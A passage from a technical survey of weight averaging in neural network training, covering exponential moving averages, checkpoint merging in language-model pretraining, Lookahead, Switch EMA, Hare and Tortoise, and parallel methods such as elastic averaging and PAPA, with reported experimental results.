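These formulas assume that a batch gives the same gradient on both paths. Sandler and colleagues checked this with a ResNet-34 on ImageNet. Over 1,000 steps, the length of the gradient on a fixed batch changed by less than 5%, and the cosine similarity between the old and new gradients generally stayed above 0.5. Gradients from two different batches were almost perpendicular.

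A second argument does not need this assumption, but it applies only after long training at a constant learning rate. In the one-weight example, the variance of the raw weight is then proportional to the learning rate. Two snapshots taken far apart are nearly independent, so averaging them roughly halves the variance, as halving the learning rate would.

To test the equivalence, Sandler and colleagues branched short side runs off a main run, each with a learning rate schedule matched to the averaging. The side runs closely matched the averages in accuracy on ImageNet and the two CIFAR datasets. The two methods produced different weights with about the same loss, but these weights were much closer together than those of two independently trained networks.

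### What a high learning rate keeps

The equivalence holds only for the last part of a run. Before that, the learning rate also determines how fast the network improves, so a high rate with averaging has an advantage over a low rate without it.

Sandler and colleagues simulated a loss that curves steeply in one direction (curvature 1) and gently in another (curvature 0.015). At a learning rate of 0.05, the distance to the minimum in the steep direction halves about every 14 steps, so soon only noise remains. In the gentle direction it halves about every 920 steps. Lowering the learning rate to 0.02 reduces the noise but lengthens this to about 2,300 steps. An EMA with a window of 450 steps removed most of the noise in the steep direction and hardly affected the gentle one, so it combined the speed of the higher rate with a low final loss.

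An ordinary schedule gets a similar result to averaging by keeping the learning rate high for most of the run and lowering it at the end, but the length of the run must be set in advance. The cosine schedule, the usual choice for language models, ties the learning rate at every step to the planned length, and a network taken from the middle of the run is noisy. If more data arrives after the learning rate has fallen, the developers have to return to an earlier point in the run or accept a poor restart. A running average provides a low-noise network at any time without changing the training run.

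### Seven tasks with tuned schedules

In *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping tested whether averaging helps runs that already have a good learning-rate schedule. They used seven tasks from AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms: click prediction, medical image reconstruction, image classification, prediction on graphs, translation, and speech recognition with two networks. The benchmark's creators set a demanding target score for each task by heavily tuning four optimisers. The baseline was NadamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, with well-tuned settings and a cosine schedule.

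The experiments used an exponential moving average (EMA) and latest weight averaging (LAWA), which Kaddour proposed in 2022. LAWA takes the plain mean of the latest $L$ weight snapshots, saved $\nu$ steps apart, so its window covers $\nu L$ steps.

Both averages reached the target scores in about 78% of the steps that NadamW needed. The estimated compute for the whole suite fell from 636 GPU-hours to 548 with LAWA and 540 with the EMA, or about 15% less. The reduction held when the researchers changed the peak learning rate, and LAWA also sped up Distributed Shampoo, a more sophisticated optimiser, on the translation task. The best window was around 1% of the planned run, though a wide range worked well on many tasks.

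The equivalence explains most of this saving. The researchers found that the averaged network in the middle of a long run performed about as well as a shorter run with faster learning-rate decay. A baseline with a shorter schedule could also have saved time, but only if its developers had known in advance how short to make the schedule. The saving also requires a target score to determine when to stop.

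For a fixed number of steps, averaging improved the best validation score only slightly on most tasks, and more notably on translation. In one of the speech networks, the gain depended on how far the learning rate fell. Averaging improved the final score substantially when the learning rate did not decay or fell only to half its peak, but when it fell to zero, the averaged and raw networks ended up almost the same.

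Averaging alone could not replace lowering the learning rate. With the learning rate held constant, even heavily tuned averages scored worse than the cosine schedule on every task except medical image reconstruction, where results varied a lot between runs. They still reached the target on click prediction and graphs, but later than the other methods.

This result applies to averages that leave the run alone. Schedule-free optimisation, which Defazio and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the average to compute each step. It keeps raw weights $z$ and a running average $x$, and takes the gradient at a point $y$ between them:

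$$y_t=(1-\beta)z_t+\beta x_t,\qquad z_{t+1}=z_t-\eta\nabla\mathcal L(y_t),\qquad x_{t+1}=\frac{t\,x_t+z_{t+1}}{t+1}.$$

The final network is $x$. With $\beta=0$, the gradient is computed at the raw weights and $x$ is the plain Polyak–Ruppert average. With $\beta$ near 1, the gradient is computed close to the average. Defazio and colleagues got strong results on AlgoPerf without any learning-rate decay, but Ajroldi and colleagues left a direct comparison between that method and their own averages to later work.

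### Windows that grow with the run

A fixed window causes trouble when nobody has decided how long to train. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Pretraining*, describe earlier experiments by Hägele and colleagues (2024), who trained at a constant learning rate and averaged over a fixed window. The average was better than the raw weights throughout training but didn't fully close the gap to a run with a decaying learning rate. Meterez and colleagues let the window grow instead. At step $t$, their EMA uses the decay

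$$\alpha_t=2^{-f/t},$$

so that the share of any past set of weights halves after about $t/f$ further steps. They used $f=25$, which gives a half-life of 4% of the steps taken so far. In the run of their smaller model, the half-life grew from about 500 steps at the shortest training length they considered to about 16,000 at the longest. A fixed half-life of 500 steps would have left too much noise at the end, and one of 16,000 would have been longer than the whole of the shortest run.

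In the one-weight example, the noise in an ordinary EMA levels off at a value proportional to $1-\alpha$. In the growing EMA, $1-\alpha_t$ is about $0.69f/t$, so the noise keeps falling in proportion to $1/t$, as it does for a uniform average of the whole run. Unlike the uniform average, the growing EMA nearly excludes the poor early weights, and those from the first half of the run make up less than a hundred-thousandth of it.

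Meterez and colleagues trained language models with 150 million and 300 million weights on web text, without repeating any of it. They measured training length in multiples of 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb known as the Chinchilla scale, and trained the smaller model for up to 32 times that amount and the larger for up to 16 times. For each doubling of the length, they tuned a separate cosine run. They compared these runs with a single run that used a growing EMA and either a constant learning rate or one that fell roughly as $1/\sqrt t$.

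In the most realistic test, the learning rate and other settings were chosen based on the loss at four times the Chinchilla length, and the same run was then continued without changes. With a constant learning rate, the 150-million-weight model's loss was never more than 0.0051 above that of the matching cosine run. With the falling learning rate, it was never more than 0.0041 above. The 300-million-weight model did better than cosine at every length from four times Chinchilla onwards. The trade-off was a worse result at the shortest length.

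They also predicted that decay should matter less when the gradients contain little noise. With batches of 4,096 sequences instead of 256, a constant learning rate with averaging was generally better than cosine at every training length beyond the shortest. In their theory for linear regression, however, a constant rate isn't always enough. Suppose the curvature of the loss in its $k$-th direction falls as $k^{-a}$ and the share of the signal in that direction falls as $k^{-b}$. If $b\le a$, earlier work had shown that a constant rate with averaging reaches the best possible pace of learning at any training length. For $a<b\le 2a$, Meterez and colleagues proved that a rate falling as $t^{-(1-a/b)}$ reaches that pace, up to logarithmic factors. The exponent is at most ½, the value they tried in practice.

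Meterez and colleagues' results don't necessarily conflict with those on AlgoPerf. Ajroldi and colleagues generally kept optimiser settings tuned for a falling learning rate, whereas Meterez and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for constant-rate runs. The growing window probably helped too. But two small models, trained with one optimiser on one dataset, are weak evidence that large runs can do without learning-rate decay.

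In *SwaFlow*, Oba, Mizuki and colleagues (2026) applied the growing EMA to flow language models, which learn to recover text from noise instead of predicting the next word. They trained a model with 3.7 billion weights on 4 trillion tokens, without lowering the learning rate after the warm-up, and saved its state every 20 billion tokens. They then reconstructed the average from the saved states, using $f=100$, with no further training. At each saved step $T_i$, the old average is multiplied by $(T_{i-1}/T_i)^{0.69f}$ and the new state makes up the rest, which is about 29% at the end of the run.

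The average lowered the held-out loss from 1.006 to 0.968 and raised accuracy on six multiple-choice tests from 41.8% to 43.4%, where guessing would give 37.5%. Most of the accuracy gain came from one test of school science questions. After instruction tuning, the averaged model still scored higher, at 44.5% compared with 43.3%. Since none of the runs lowered the learning rate, the experiment shows how much noise a constant rate leaves, but not whether averaging works better than lowering the rate.

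Xue, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model*, compared three EMA decays with no EMA for a model that predicts the words of a text in any order. All three lowered the loss, and the longest window, with a decay of 0.9999, lowered it most. The comparison varied only the EMA, so it doesn't show whether lowering the learning rate would have worked as well.

### Merging checkpoints of one pretraining run

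Developers of large language models now often average the saved states, or checkpoints, of a single pretraining run. They call this merging, although the checkpoints' units need no matching. Merging suits the warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and falls at the end.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, tested merging at ByteDance on mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Merging checkpoints from the phase with a constant learning rate raised scores on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, from 31.1 to 36.6 for a model with 13 billion weights and from 54.3 to 61.6 for one with 100 billion. They then split a run of the smaller model after 1.4 trillion tokens and trained both branches on another 250 billion, one at a constant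 learning rate and one with decay. At first, merged checkpoints from the constant branch were clearly better than the unmerged checkpoints of either branch, but later they were about level with the decayed branch.

The spacing of the checkpoints mattered most early in training. After 204 billion tokens, merging checkpoints 16 or 32 billion tokens apart gave a worse model than not merging, because it mixed in weights from the unstable start. Spacing made less difference later. Once training was complete, merging 15 checkpoints scored nearly a point higher than merging three.

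Tian and colleagues, at Ant Group, found that merging checkpoints worked better than decaying the learning rate. They took a model with 16.3 billion weights, already trained on 10.2 trillion tokens, and trained it for another 400 billion tokens, once at a constant rate and once with decay. Averaged over a set of benchmarks, the merged checkpoints from the constant-rate branch scored 63.95 and the decayed branch scored 62.67. The amount of training the merged checkpoints spanned mattered more than their number or spacing. The gap probably overstates the advantage of merging somewhat, because they reported the checkpoint with the best average score from each branch and tried several merging windows on the constant-rate one.

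Reports from 2026 mostly agree that the gain from merging checkpoints depends on the learning rate at which the run saved them. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), merging improved average accuracy on 12 benchmarks by 2 to 4 points while the learning rate was constant, and the advantage faded as the rate fell. The developers used merged models to track progress without separate decay runs, which would have taken roughly 16% of the pretraining compute. They still released a merged model, with a window of 500 billion tokens.

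*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a much narrower merge of the last six checkpoints, which spanned about 8 billion tokens, and reports that the merged model was consistently better than any single checkpoint in that window. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports less success with merging checkpoints from the period when the learning rate was falling. It compares 22 merges with the single checkpoint that would otherwise have been released, and concludes that merging was not a decisive source of extra capability.

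A plain average seems to be enough for merging checkpoints from one run. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) compares simple averages of checkpoints from a constant-rate run with DARE and TIES, two methods for combining models fine-tuned on different tasks. DARE randomly drops part of each model's changes and rescales the rest. The simple averages did better, and the paper's explanation is that they smooth out noise but preserve the many small changes that build up consistently during training.

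### Faster training or better generalisation

Held-out loss can fall because the optimiser got closer to the minimum of the training loss, or because it found weights that do better on new data at the same training loss. The equivalence between running averages and lowering the learning rate concerns only the first cause, and Sandler and colleagues left the link to generalisation open.

When a language model is trained in a single pass over its data, better optimisation is hard to distinguish from better generalisation, because every batch is new to the model and the loss on it already measures performance on unseen text. If averaging improves a run with a constant learning rate, the simplest explanation is that the raw weights were noisy, and lowering the learning rate would have removed much of the same noise. The gains from averaging therefore count mainly as faster or more flexible optimisation.

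The small gains in final score on AlgoPerf suggest that averaging adds little generalisation beyond a good schedule. Morales-Brotons and colleagues measured larger gains, but these may have come from early stopping. Image classifiers see the same photographs hundreds of times, so they can fit the training set ever more closely while getting worse on new images. The EMAs in that study peaked well before the end of training, when the raw network had not yet fully fitted its training labels. By the equivalence between averaging and lowering the learning rate, such an EMA resembles a run whose learning rate fell quickly and which then stopped early. That would also explain why the gains were largest when many labels were wrong. Comparison with a full-length SGD run can't show whether the gains came from averaging or from stopping at a better time. The right control is a set of shorter cosine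 runs, each tuned for its own length.

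## Putting the average back into the run

With feedback, the optimiser continues from the average instead of the raw weights, so the run can end at different weights. But the average lags behind the raw weights, so each restart from the average loses some of the run's progress along with its noise.

### Lookahead

Zhang, Lucas and colleagues (2019), in *Lookahead Optimizer*, keep two sets of weights, fast weights $\theta$ and slow weights $\phi$. Training proceeds in rounds:

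1. Set the fast weights equal to the slow weights.
2. Take $k$ ordinary steps on the fast weights with any optimiser, such as SGD or Adam.
3. Move the slow weights a fraction $s$ of the way to the point the fast weights reached: $\phi\leftarrow\phi+s(\theta-\phi)$.

The next round starts from the new slow weights. With $k=5$ and $s=0.5$, the values Zhang and colleagues used on ImageNet, the weights move halfway back to where the round began after every fifth step. The slow weights are therefore an EMA, with decay $1-s$, of the points where the rounds ended, and Lookahead returns them as the final network. The method needs one extra copy of the weights and very little extra arithmetic.

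Zhang and colleagues derived how much noise remains on a quadratic loss. For a single weight that each SGD step multiplies by $b$, their formula simplifies to

$$\frac{\text{variance with Lookahead}}{\text{variance with SGD}}=\frac{s(1+b^k)}{s(1+b^k)+2(1-s)} .$$

In the one-weight example above, with $b=0.9$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the slow weights have 44% of the variance of plain SGD. They also approach the minimum more slowly, closing about 20% of the remaining distance per round, compared with 41% for five plain SGD steps.

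SGD can reach the same low variance by cutting its learning rate to about 0.046, and it then approaches the minimum at nearly the same pace as Lookahead. Lookahead is faster only in directions where the loss curves gently. There it moves like SGD with a rate of 0.05, about 10% faster, and the advantage grows to about 23% if both start from a rate of 0.3. Zhang and colleagues simulated a loss with many curvatures, compared settings that level off at the same loss, and also found that Lookahead gets there sooner. On a quadratic, then, Lookahead mostly resembles SGD with a lower learning rate, with some extra speed.

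The same pattern shows up in real networks. Zhang and colleagues measured the test accuracy of a CIFAR classifier after each of 60 fast steps in epoch 65. Accuracy tended to fall within a round, and the slow step restored it. Their main comparisons gave every method the same amount of training data:

| Task | Optimiser alone | With Lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, accuracy (%) | 95.23 | 95.27 |
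| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, accuracy (%) | 78.24 | 78.34 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, accuracy after 50 epochs (%) | 74.43 | 75.13 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, accuracy after 60 epochs (%) | 75.15 | 75.49 |
| Penn Treebank, recurrent language model, test perplexity (lower is better) | 59.33 | 57.72 |
| English–German translation, BLEU score (higher is better) | 24.6 | 24.7 |

Lookahead's gains on CIFAR are smaller than the spread between repeated runs. Elsewhere in the same paper, a weaker SGD baseline scores 77.72% on CIFAR-100, and every Lookahead setting beats it. The gap between the two SGD baselines is five times Lookahead's lead over the stronger one.

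On ImageNet, Lookahead's lead shrank from 0.7 points to 0.3 in ten epochs, which looks more like faster training than a better final network. The improvement was more substantial on Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, where perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per word) fell by 1.6 on both the training and test text. Lookahead therefore fitted the data better without changing the gap between training and test results. Zhang and colleagues also ran an extra search over Lookahead's settings after tuning the baselines, which slightly favours Lookahead.

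Later work on language models has kept the two-speed structure but changed the slow step. *SNOO* (Kallusky, 2025) adds Nesterov momentum, so the slow weights continue part of their movement from earlier rounds instead of being held back as in Lookahead. Kallusky reports gains equivalent to 1.5 to 2.5 times the compute in language-model training, with larger gains for larger models, and attributes the surprisingly good performance of single-worker DiLoCo to the same momentum. *EMA-Nesterov* (2026) rewrites SNOO as a form of Nesterov's accelerated method that acts once every $k$ steps. These results support the two-loop design, but they are weak evidence for averaging, because momentum on the slow step counteracts the damping from averaging.

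### Switch EMA

*Switch EMA* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2024) adds one line of code to an ordinary EMA. At the end of every epoch, this line copies the EMA into the weights being trained, and the optimiser continues from there. The finished network is the EMA. The default decay was 0.999 per step.

Switch EMA beat the plain optimiser on all 13 network designs tested on CIFAR-100, by 0.8 points on average. It beat an EMA without feedback by 0.3 points on average, with leads ranging from 0.08 for a WideResNet to 0.59 for a ResNeXt. Lookahead gave smaller gains on most networks and did worse than the plain optimiser on the WideResNet, with 81.20% against 81.94%. Each network was trained for 200 epochs, and the results for each are averages of three runs.

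On ImageNet, Switch EMA's gains over the plain optimiser ranged from 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. The largest was for a vision transformer, whose accuracy rose from 76.1% to 77.4%, but an EMA without feedback reached 77.3%. Switch EMA also improved the language results, but only by a tiny amount. When Li and colleagues trained BERT, a text-encoding transformer, on Wikipedia articles, perplexity was 29.92 with the plain optimiser, 29.57 with an EMA and 29.46 with Switch EMA.

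A difference of 0.3 points is hard to interpret when repeated runs of similar image classifiers vary by 0.1 to 0.3, though its consistent direction is some evidence of a real effect. The EMA that Switch EMA beats may also not be the best one available. On CIFAR-100, Switch EMA raised a ResNet-18 from 76.91% to 77.61%, a gain of 0.7 points. Morales-Brotons and colleagues gained 0.9 points with the same design by choosing when to stop, using an EMA that was never copied back into the training weights. The recipes differ, so the comparison is rough.

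Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that Switch EMA has less noise than either SGD or an EMA on a quadratic loss. Multiplying out their coefficients gives a variance of

$$\frac{a\eta h}{2-a\eta h}\,\Sigma,$$

where $a$ is the share of the newest weights in the EMA, $h$ the curvature and $\Sigma$ the variance of the noise in the minimum that each batch presents. This is exactly the variance of SGD with its learning rate multiplied by $a$. The argument therefore describes a run with much smaller steps and leaves out the once-per-epoch schedule that the experiments used.

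### Two masses on a spring

Lookahead and Switch EMA restart the run at intervals. Patsenker, Li and Kluger (2023), in *Exponential weight averaging as damped harmonic motion*, apply feedback at every step. They picture the trained weights $w_1$ and the average $w_2$ as two masses, $m_1$ and $m_2$, joined by a spring of stiffness $\kappa$. The gradient pushes on $w_1$ only, and the spring pulls the two together. Friction is set so high that neither mass keeps any speed from one step to the next. If $w_1^*$ is the point the optimiser would move to, one step becomes

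$$w_1\leftarrow(1-p_1)\,w_1^*+p_1w_2,\qquad w_2\leftarrow(1-p_2)\,w_2+p_2w_1,\qquad p_i=\frac{\kappa}{2m_i}.$$

When the mass $m_1$ is infinite, $p_1=0$, so the spring cannot move the trained weights and $w_2$ is an ordinary EMA. A finite $m_1$ gives the method that Patsenker and colleagues call BELAY.

In the analogy, feedback slows the run because a gradient pushing steadily in one direction has to move both masses. With a weak spring, the pair moves at about $m_1/(m_1+m_2)$ times the speed of the optimiser alone, or about half the speed when the masses are equal. A higher learning rate can make up for this, and stability at high learning rates is the main advantage that Patsenker and colleagues claim.

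The evidence from Patsenker and colleagues is thin. On two-dimensional test functions at high learning rates, both BELAY and a plain EMA converged without serious instability when combined with Adam, so feedback was not essential. In a small test on generating handwritten digits, BELAY reached a test loss of 0.040 and an FID of 15.2, compared with 0.061 and 18.1 for the EMA. They give no spread across repeated runs for these figures.

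### When restarting from the average fails

Morales-Brotons and colleagues tried almost the same thing as Switch EMA and got the opposite result. They trained a ResNet-18 on 80% of the CIFAR-100 training images and copied the EMA into the trained weights once per epoch. With these restarts, accuracy on the remaining images was 74.47%, compared with 75.83% for SGD without them. The EMA of the restarted run was also worse than the EMA of the run without restarts.

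They had expected a head start, because an EMA is much better than the raw weights early in training. They tentatively suggest that the EMA is a good point in the neighbourhood the run has already reached, but doesn't move the run to a better one. Once training resumes, noisy steps soon undo the gain. The one-weight example supports this: after a restart from a noise-free point, the variance returns to 88% of its usual level within ten steps, and an epoch in this experiment has about 312 steps.

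That accounts for a lack of benefit but not for a loss of 1.4 points. A likely reason for the loss is lag. Suppose the raw weights move steadily in one direction for $n$ steps after a restart. The EMA with decay $\alpha$ then covers only a share

$$1-\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha^n)}{n(1-\alpha)}$$

of that distance, and the next restart discards the rest. Morales-Brotons and colleagues used a decay equivalent to 0.9995 per step, a window of 2,000 steps, and restarted after 312. Once the decay had reached its full value, each restart would have kept about 8% of the steady movement. In the directions where a network learns slowly, this is like cutting the learning rate by a factor of twelve.

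The same formula gives rough figures for the other experiments. The Switch EMA entry assumes batches of 128 images, and the entry for *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2024) covers the image experiments discussed below.

| Experiment | Steps between restarts | Steady movement kept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morales-Brotons and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 312 | about 8% | 1.4 points below SGD |
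| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 391 | about 17% | 0.1 to 0.6 points above an EMA |
| Lee and colleagues, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 1,950 | about 56% | above an EMA |
| Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 5 | 80% | 0.1 points above SGD |

The ordering fits, but four experiments with different recipes cannot settle the matter, and Li and colleagues' test of the switching interval fits only in part. With DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, switching every epoch gave 80.6%, compared with 80.0% for the plain optimiser. Switching every half epoch, which keeps less of the movement, gave 79.5%. Switching every five epochs should keep more, but gave only 78.9%. For the WideResNet, the results for all four intervals they tried were within 0.3 points of each other.

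The learning rate could also matter, because in Morales-Brotons and colleagues' run it fell to zero, which left less noise for a restart to remove. So could the way a restart affects the optimiser's stored state. Li and colleagues suggest that frequent switching disrupts the running statistics that Adam-type optimisers keep, and Zhang and colleagues found that Lookahead scored 95.15% on CIFAR-10 when it kept SGD's momentum between rounds and 94.91% when it reset it. SGD alone can't be the cause, because Switch EMA also improved networks trained with SGD. The choice of which weights to evaluate can't be the cause either, because both the raw and the averaged weights of the restarted run were worse.

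Li and colleagues cite two 2022 studies, on the methods LAWA and PSWA, which found that averaging inside the run sped up convergence but did not guarantee a better final network. *VISTA* (2026) includes a variant that averages earlier checkpoints after each epoch, giving more weight to those that add most on held-out data, and then blends the trained weights towards that average. It scored 76.60% on CIFAR-100, compared with 78.66% for ordinary training with early stopping. The evidence for feeding a running average back into a single run is weak when the dataset is fixed and the schedule is well tuned. It still lacks a single experiment that varies the window and the interval together and retunes the learning rate each time.

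### Resets for networks that must keep learning

The case for feeding the average back into training is stronger when the data change during the run. A network trained for a long time on one set of data often learns less well from the next, which is called loss of plasticity. Lee and colleagues distinguished two forms of it, failing to fit new training data and failing to generalise from them.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained first on 10% of the data with half the labels randomised, and then on the full dataset with correct labels, reached 70.4% test accuracy, compared with 83.5% for the same design trained from scratch. On Tiny ImageNet, the same pretraining lowered a VGG-16's test accuracy from 43.9% to 11.5%. In both cases, the pretrained network fitted the final training set almost as well as the fresh one, so only its generalisation suffered. Methods that help a network go on fitting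 new data, such as reviving inactive units, barely changed these test scores. Moving the weights most of the way back to their initial values before the second phase raised the scores, but it also erases useful knowledge.

Lee and colleagues' alternative, Hare and Tortoise, is a less drastic reset. The hare is the network that the optimiser trains, and the tortoise is an EMA of the hare's weights. The tortoise makes the predictions, and its weights replace the hare's at regular intervals. The image experiments used a decay of 0.999 and a reset every 10 epochs.

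Of the single-run studies, this one comes closest to separating the effect of feeding the average back into training from the effect of averaging alone, because Lee and colleagues also ran an EMA with the same decay and no resets. Hare and Tortoise did better than the EMA on all three image tasks, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it also beat networks trained from scratch. On Tiny ImageNet, where the early training did the most damage, returning the weights towards their initial values worked better. Lee and colleagues suggest that resets let the hare escape poor solutions that rely on spurious features. This is consistent with the finding that an EMA fits wrong labels later than the raw weights do, since resetting the hare to the tortoise probably removes some of the hare's most recent memorisation.

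They then divided each dataset into ten parts and added one part at a time, while reducing the share of wrong labels from half to none. The ranking stayed the same, and Hare and Tortoise avoided the sudden drops in accuracy that follow a full reset. When the network could revisit only 5,000 stored images, Hare and Tortoise's disadvantage on Tiny ImageNet shrank, presumably because a full reset does more harm when less of the old data is available.

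In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from its own trial and error, the data change constantly. Many algorithms already keep an EMA, called the target network, to produce the values that the trained network learns to predict. Hare and Tortoise therefore takes one more line of code, which copies the target network into the trained one every 4,000 updates. Lee and colleagues tested this on 26 Atari games with a small budget of play. They scored it by the average over the middle half of results, on a scale where 1 is human performance:

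| Algorithm | Without Hare and Tortoise | With it |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 0.243 | 0.287 |
| DrQ, last layers reset every 40,000 steps | 0.288 | 0.328 |
| BBF, without its extra prediction task | 0.826 | 0.891 |

Resetting DrQ's last layers every 20,000 steps scored 0.332, higher than any of the DrQ variants in the table. BBF with its extra prediction task scored 0.940 but took twice the computing time. The BBF baseline comes from the original publication, not a new run, so part of that gain may come from differences in set-up.

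Hare and Tortoise is now a common point of comparison. *NeuMoSync* (2026) uses it as a baseline for continual learning, and *CoPeP* (2026) tested it on protein language models trained on successive yearly versions of a database. Every continual-learning method tested in *CoPeP*, including Hare and Tortoise, beat simply continuing to train, but replaying old data worked best. *AltNet* (2025) avoids the drop in performance after a reset without any averaging. It trains two networks on the same experience, resets the active one at fixed intervals and lets the other take over.

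### Feedback without copying weights

An average can also influence training without replacing any weights. *EMASAM* (Ratchatorn and Tanaka, 2026) uses an EMA of the weights to choose where to compute the gradient. It modifies sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each gradient at a nearby point of higher loss. This favours flat minima but needs two gradients per step. EMASAM instead starts from the EMA and moves a fixed distance $\rho$ in the direction of the current weights, so it needs only one gradient, which it applies to the current weights. In tuning runs with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, accuracy varied from about 81.2% to 82.3% as $\rho$ went from 0.01 to 5. Repeated runs differed by up to half a point, so the choice of $\rho$ seems to matter little.

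The most widely used form of feedback passes through the training targets. Tarvainen and Valpola introduced Mean Teacher in 2017 for learning from partly labelled images. An EMA of the network acts as a teacher, and the trained network, the student, learns to match the teacher's outputs. Only the student receives gradients, and it can learn from the average without having its weights pulled toward it. BYOL and DINO use the same arrangement to learn from images without labels, and the DINO paper reports that the teacher outperforms the student throughout training. The BYOL paper attributes the benefit to the slow, steady change of the targets, while Morales-Brotons and colleagues argue that the quality of the averaged network matters too. In Li and colleagues' ImageNet tests, BYOL scored 65.49% without an EMA and 69.78% with one, and copying the EMA into the trained weights as well added only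 0.18 points. *VISTA* found a similar contrast on CIFAR-100, where its main method, which teaches a network from its own earlier versions, reached 80.25%, nearly four points more than blending the weights.

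## Pulling parallel runs gently toward their mean

A single run that restarts from its own average can only return to a region it has already explored. Parallel runs provide more varied weights to average, because each trains on different batches and makes different errors. Repeatedly pulling each run slightly toward the population mean throughout training can keep the runs close enough together to be averaged while still letting them differ.

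### Elastic averaging

Zhang, Choromanska and LeCun (2014), in *Deep learning with Elastic Averaging SGD*, proposed such pulls as a way to spread training over several machines that communicate only occasionally. Each of $p$ workers trains its own copy of the weights, $x_i$, on its own batches. A central server stores one more set of weights, the centre $c$. The training objective gains a penalty $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\|x_i-c\|^2$ for each worker, which is the energy of a spring of stiffness $\rho$ between that worker and the centre. Gradient descent on the new objective gives two rules:

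$$x_i\leftarrow x_i-\eta g_i-\eta\rho\,(x_i-c),\qquad c\leftarrow c+\eta\rho\sum_{i=1}^{p}(x_i-c).$$

Each spring pulls a worker and the centre toward each other. For example, suppose three workers have single weights of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.7, the centre is at 1.0, and $\eta\rho=0.01$. Without gradients, one step leaves the first worker at 1.0 and moves the other two to 1.198 and 1.693 and the centre to 1.009.

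The second rule can also be written as $c\leftarrow(1-p\eta\rho)\,c+p\eta\rho\,\bar x$, where $\bar x$ is the population mean. The moving centre is therefore an EMA of the population mean, so it averages over both workers and time. The method returns this centre network.

Zhang and colleagues treated the distance between workers as useful, whereas most parallel methods of the time treated it as an error. They argued that the loss of a deep network has many local optima, so workers that wander further from the centre may find better ones. Workers can wander further if the pull toward the centre is weaker or if they communicate with the server less often. Their tests used image classifiers on CIFAR and ImageNet.

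The workers' exploration was limited because they all started from the same weights. When they started from different random weights, the method got trapped early in training, before the interchangeable hidden units had taken on separate roles.

### How PAPA works

Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues instead designed PopulAtion Parameter Averaging (PAPA) to produce one network that generalises better, even though this meant training several. Parallel workers usually split a dataset, but every PAPA network trains on all of it.

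The networks start from different random weights and see the data in different orders. Each also draws its own settings for four augmentation and regularisation methods: blending two images, pasting a patch of one image into another, blanking out part of an image, and setting the target probability of the correct label slightly below 1. Some networks may draw a strong version of one of these and others none.

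Every 10 optimiser steps, each network $\theta_j$ moves a little toward the current population mean $\bar\theta$:

$$\theta_j\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta_j+(1-\alpha)\,\bar\theta,\qquad \alpha=0.99 .$$

PAPA pulls the networks toward their current mean rather than a stored centre. If three networks have the weights 1.0, 1.2 and 1.7, the mean is 1.3 and one pull changes them to 1.003, 1.201 and 1.696. This leaves the mean at 1.3 and shrinks each weight's distance from it by 1%. Without gradient updates, the spread would halve after about 69 pulls, or 690 steps, which is slightly less than one epoch in the CIFAR experiments.

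That is slow compared with a training step but fast compared with a run of 300 epochs. By the same arithmetic, only about 2% of a difference between two random starts would remain after five epochs, which may be why random starts do no harm here. Five epochs is 1.7% of a PAPA run, which is within the range of shared training that Frankle and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 classifiers needed to end up in one basin. Gradients keep creating new differences, so the spread settles at the level where they balance the pull toward the mean.

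The balance would shift during training if the pull stayed the same, because the learning rate falls along a cosine curve from 0.1 to 0.0001. Smaller steps separate the networks less, so a constant pull would squeeze out the differences that make averaging worthwhile. PAPA therefore weakens the pull in proportion to the learning rate:

$$1-\alpha'=\frac{\eta}{\eta_0}\,(1-\alpha),$$

where $\eta_0$ is the initial learning rate. In the language of elastic averaging, this keeps the stiffness of the spring constant at about 0.01. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.99, the spring would end up 1,000 times as stiff relative to the gradient. Under the rule, $\alpha'$ is 0.999 by the time the learning rate reaches 0.01, and the spread then takes about nine epochs to halve.

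PAPA ends by merging all its networks into a plain average of their weights. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues also tried greedy soups, but the plain average was usually better. For ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100, the plain average scored 82.08% and the greedy soup 81.76%, presumably because every network was worth including.

### Accuracy on images

The main experiments compare networks trained with PAPA to the same number trained independently. The table includes the ensemble of the independent networks and their greedy soup, which for networks trained from scratch is the single network with the best held-out accuracy. All figures are test accuracy in per cent.

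| Dataset and network | Networks | Independent: ensemble | Independent: greedy soup | PAPA: merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 10 | 95.2 | 94.0 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10 | 97.5 | 96.8 | 97.4 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 10 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 79.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 10 | 84.3 | 80.2 | 82.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3 | 78.7 | 76.8 | 78.4 |
| Fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, EfficientNetV2-S | 2 | 91.7 | 91.3 | 91.4 |
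| Fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, EVA-02-Ti | 4 | 90.6 | 90.4 | 90.6 |
| Fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, ConViT-Ti | 5 | 88.8 | 87.9 | 88.4 |

When the networks were trained from scratch, PAPA's merged model beat the best independent network by 0.6 to 1.9 points. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it came within 0.1 to 0.4 points of the ensemble, while needing only as much compute to run as one network. On CIFAR-100 it closed less than half of the gap between the best independent network and the ensemble.
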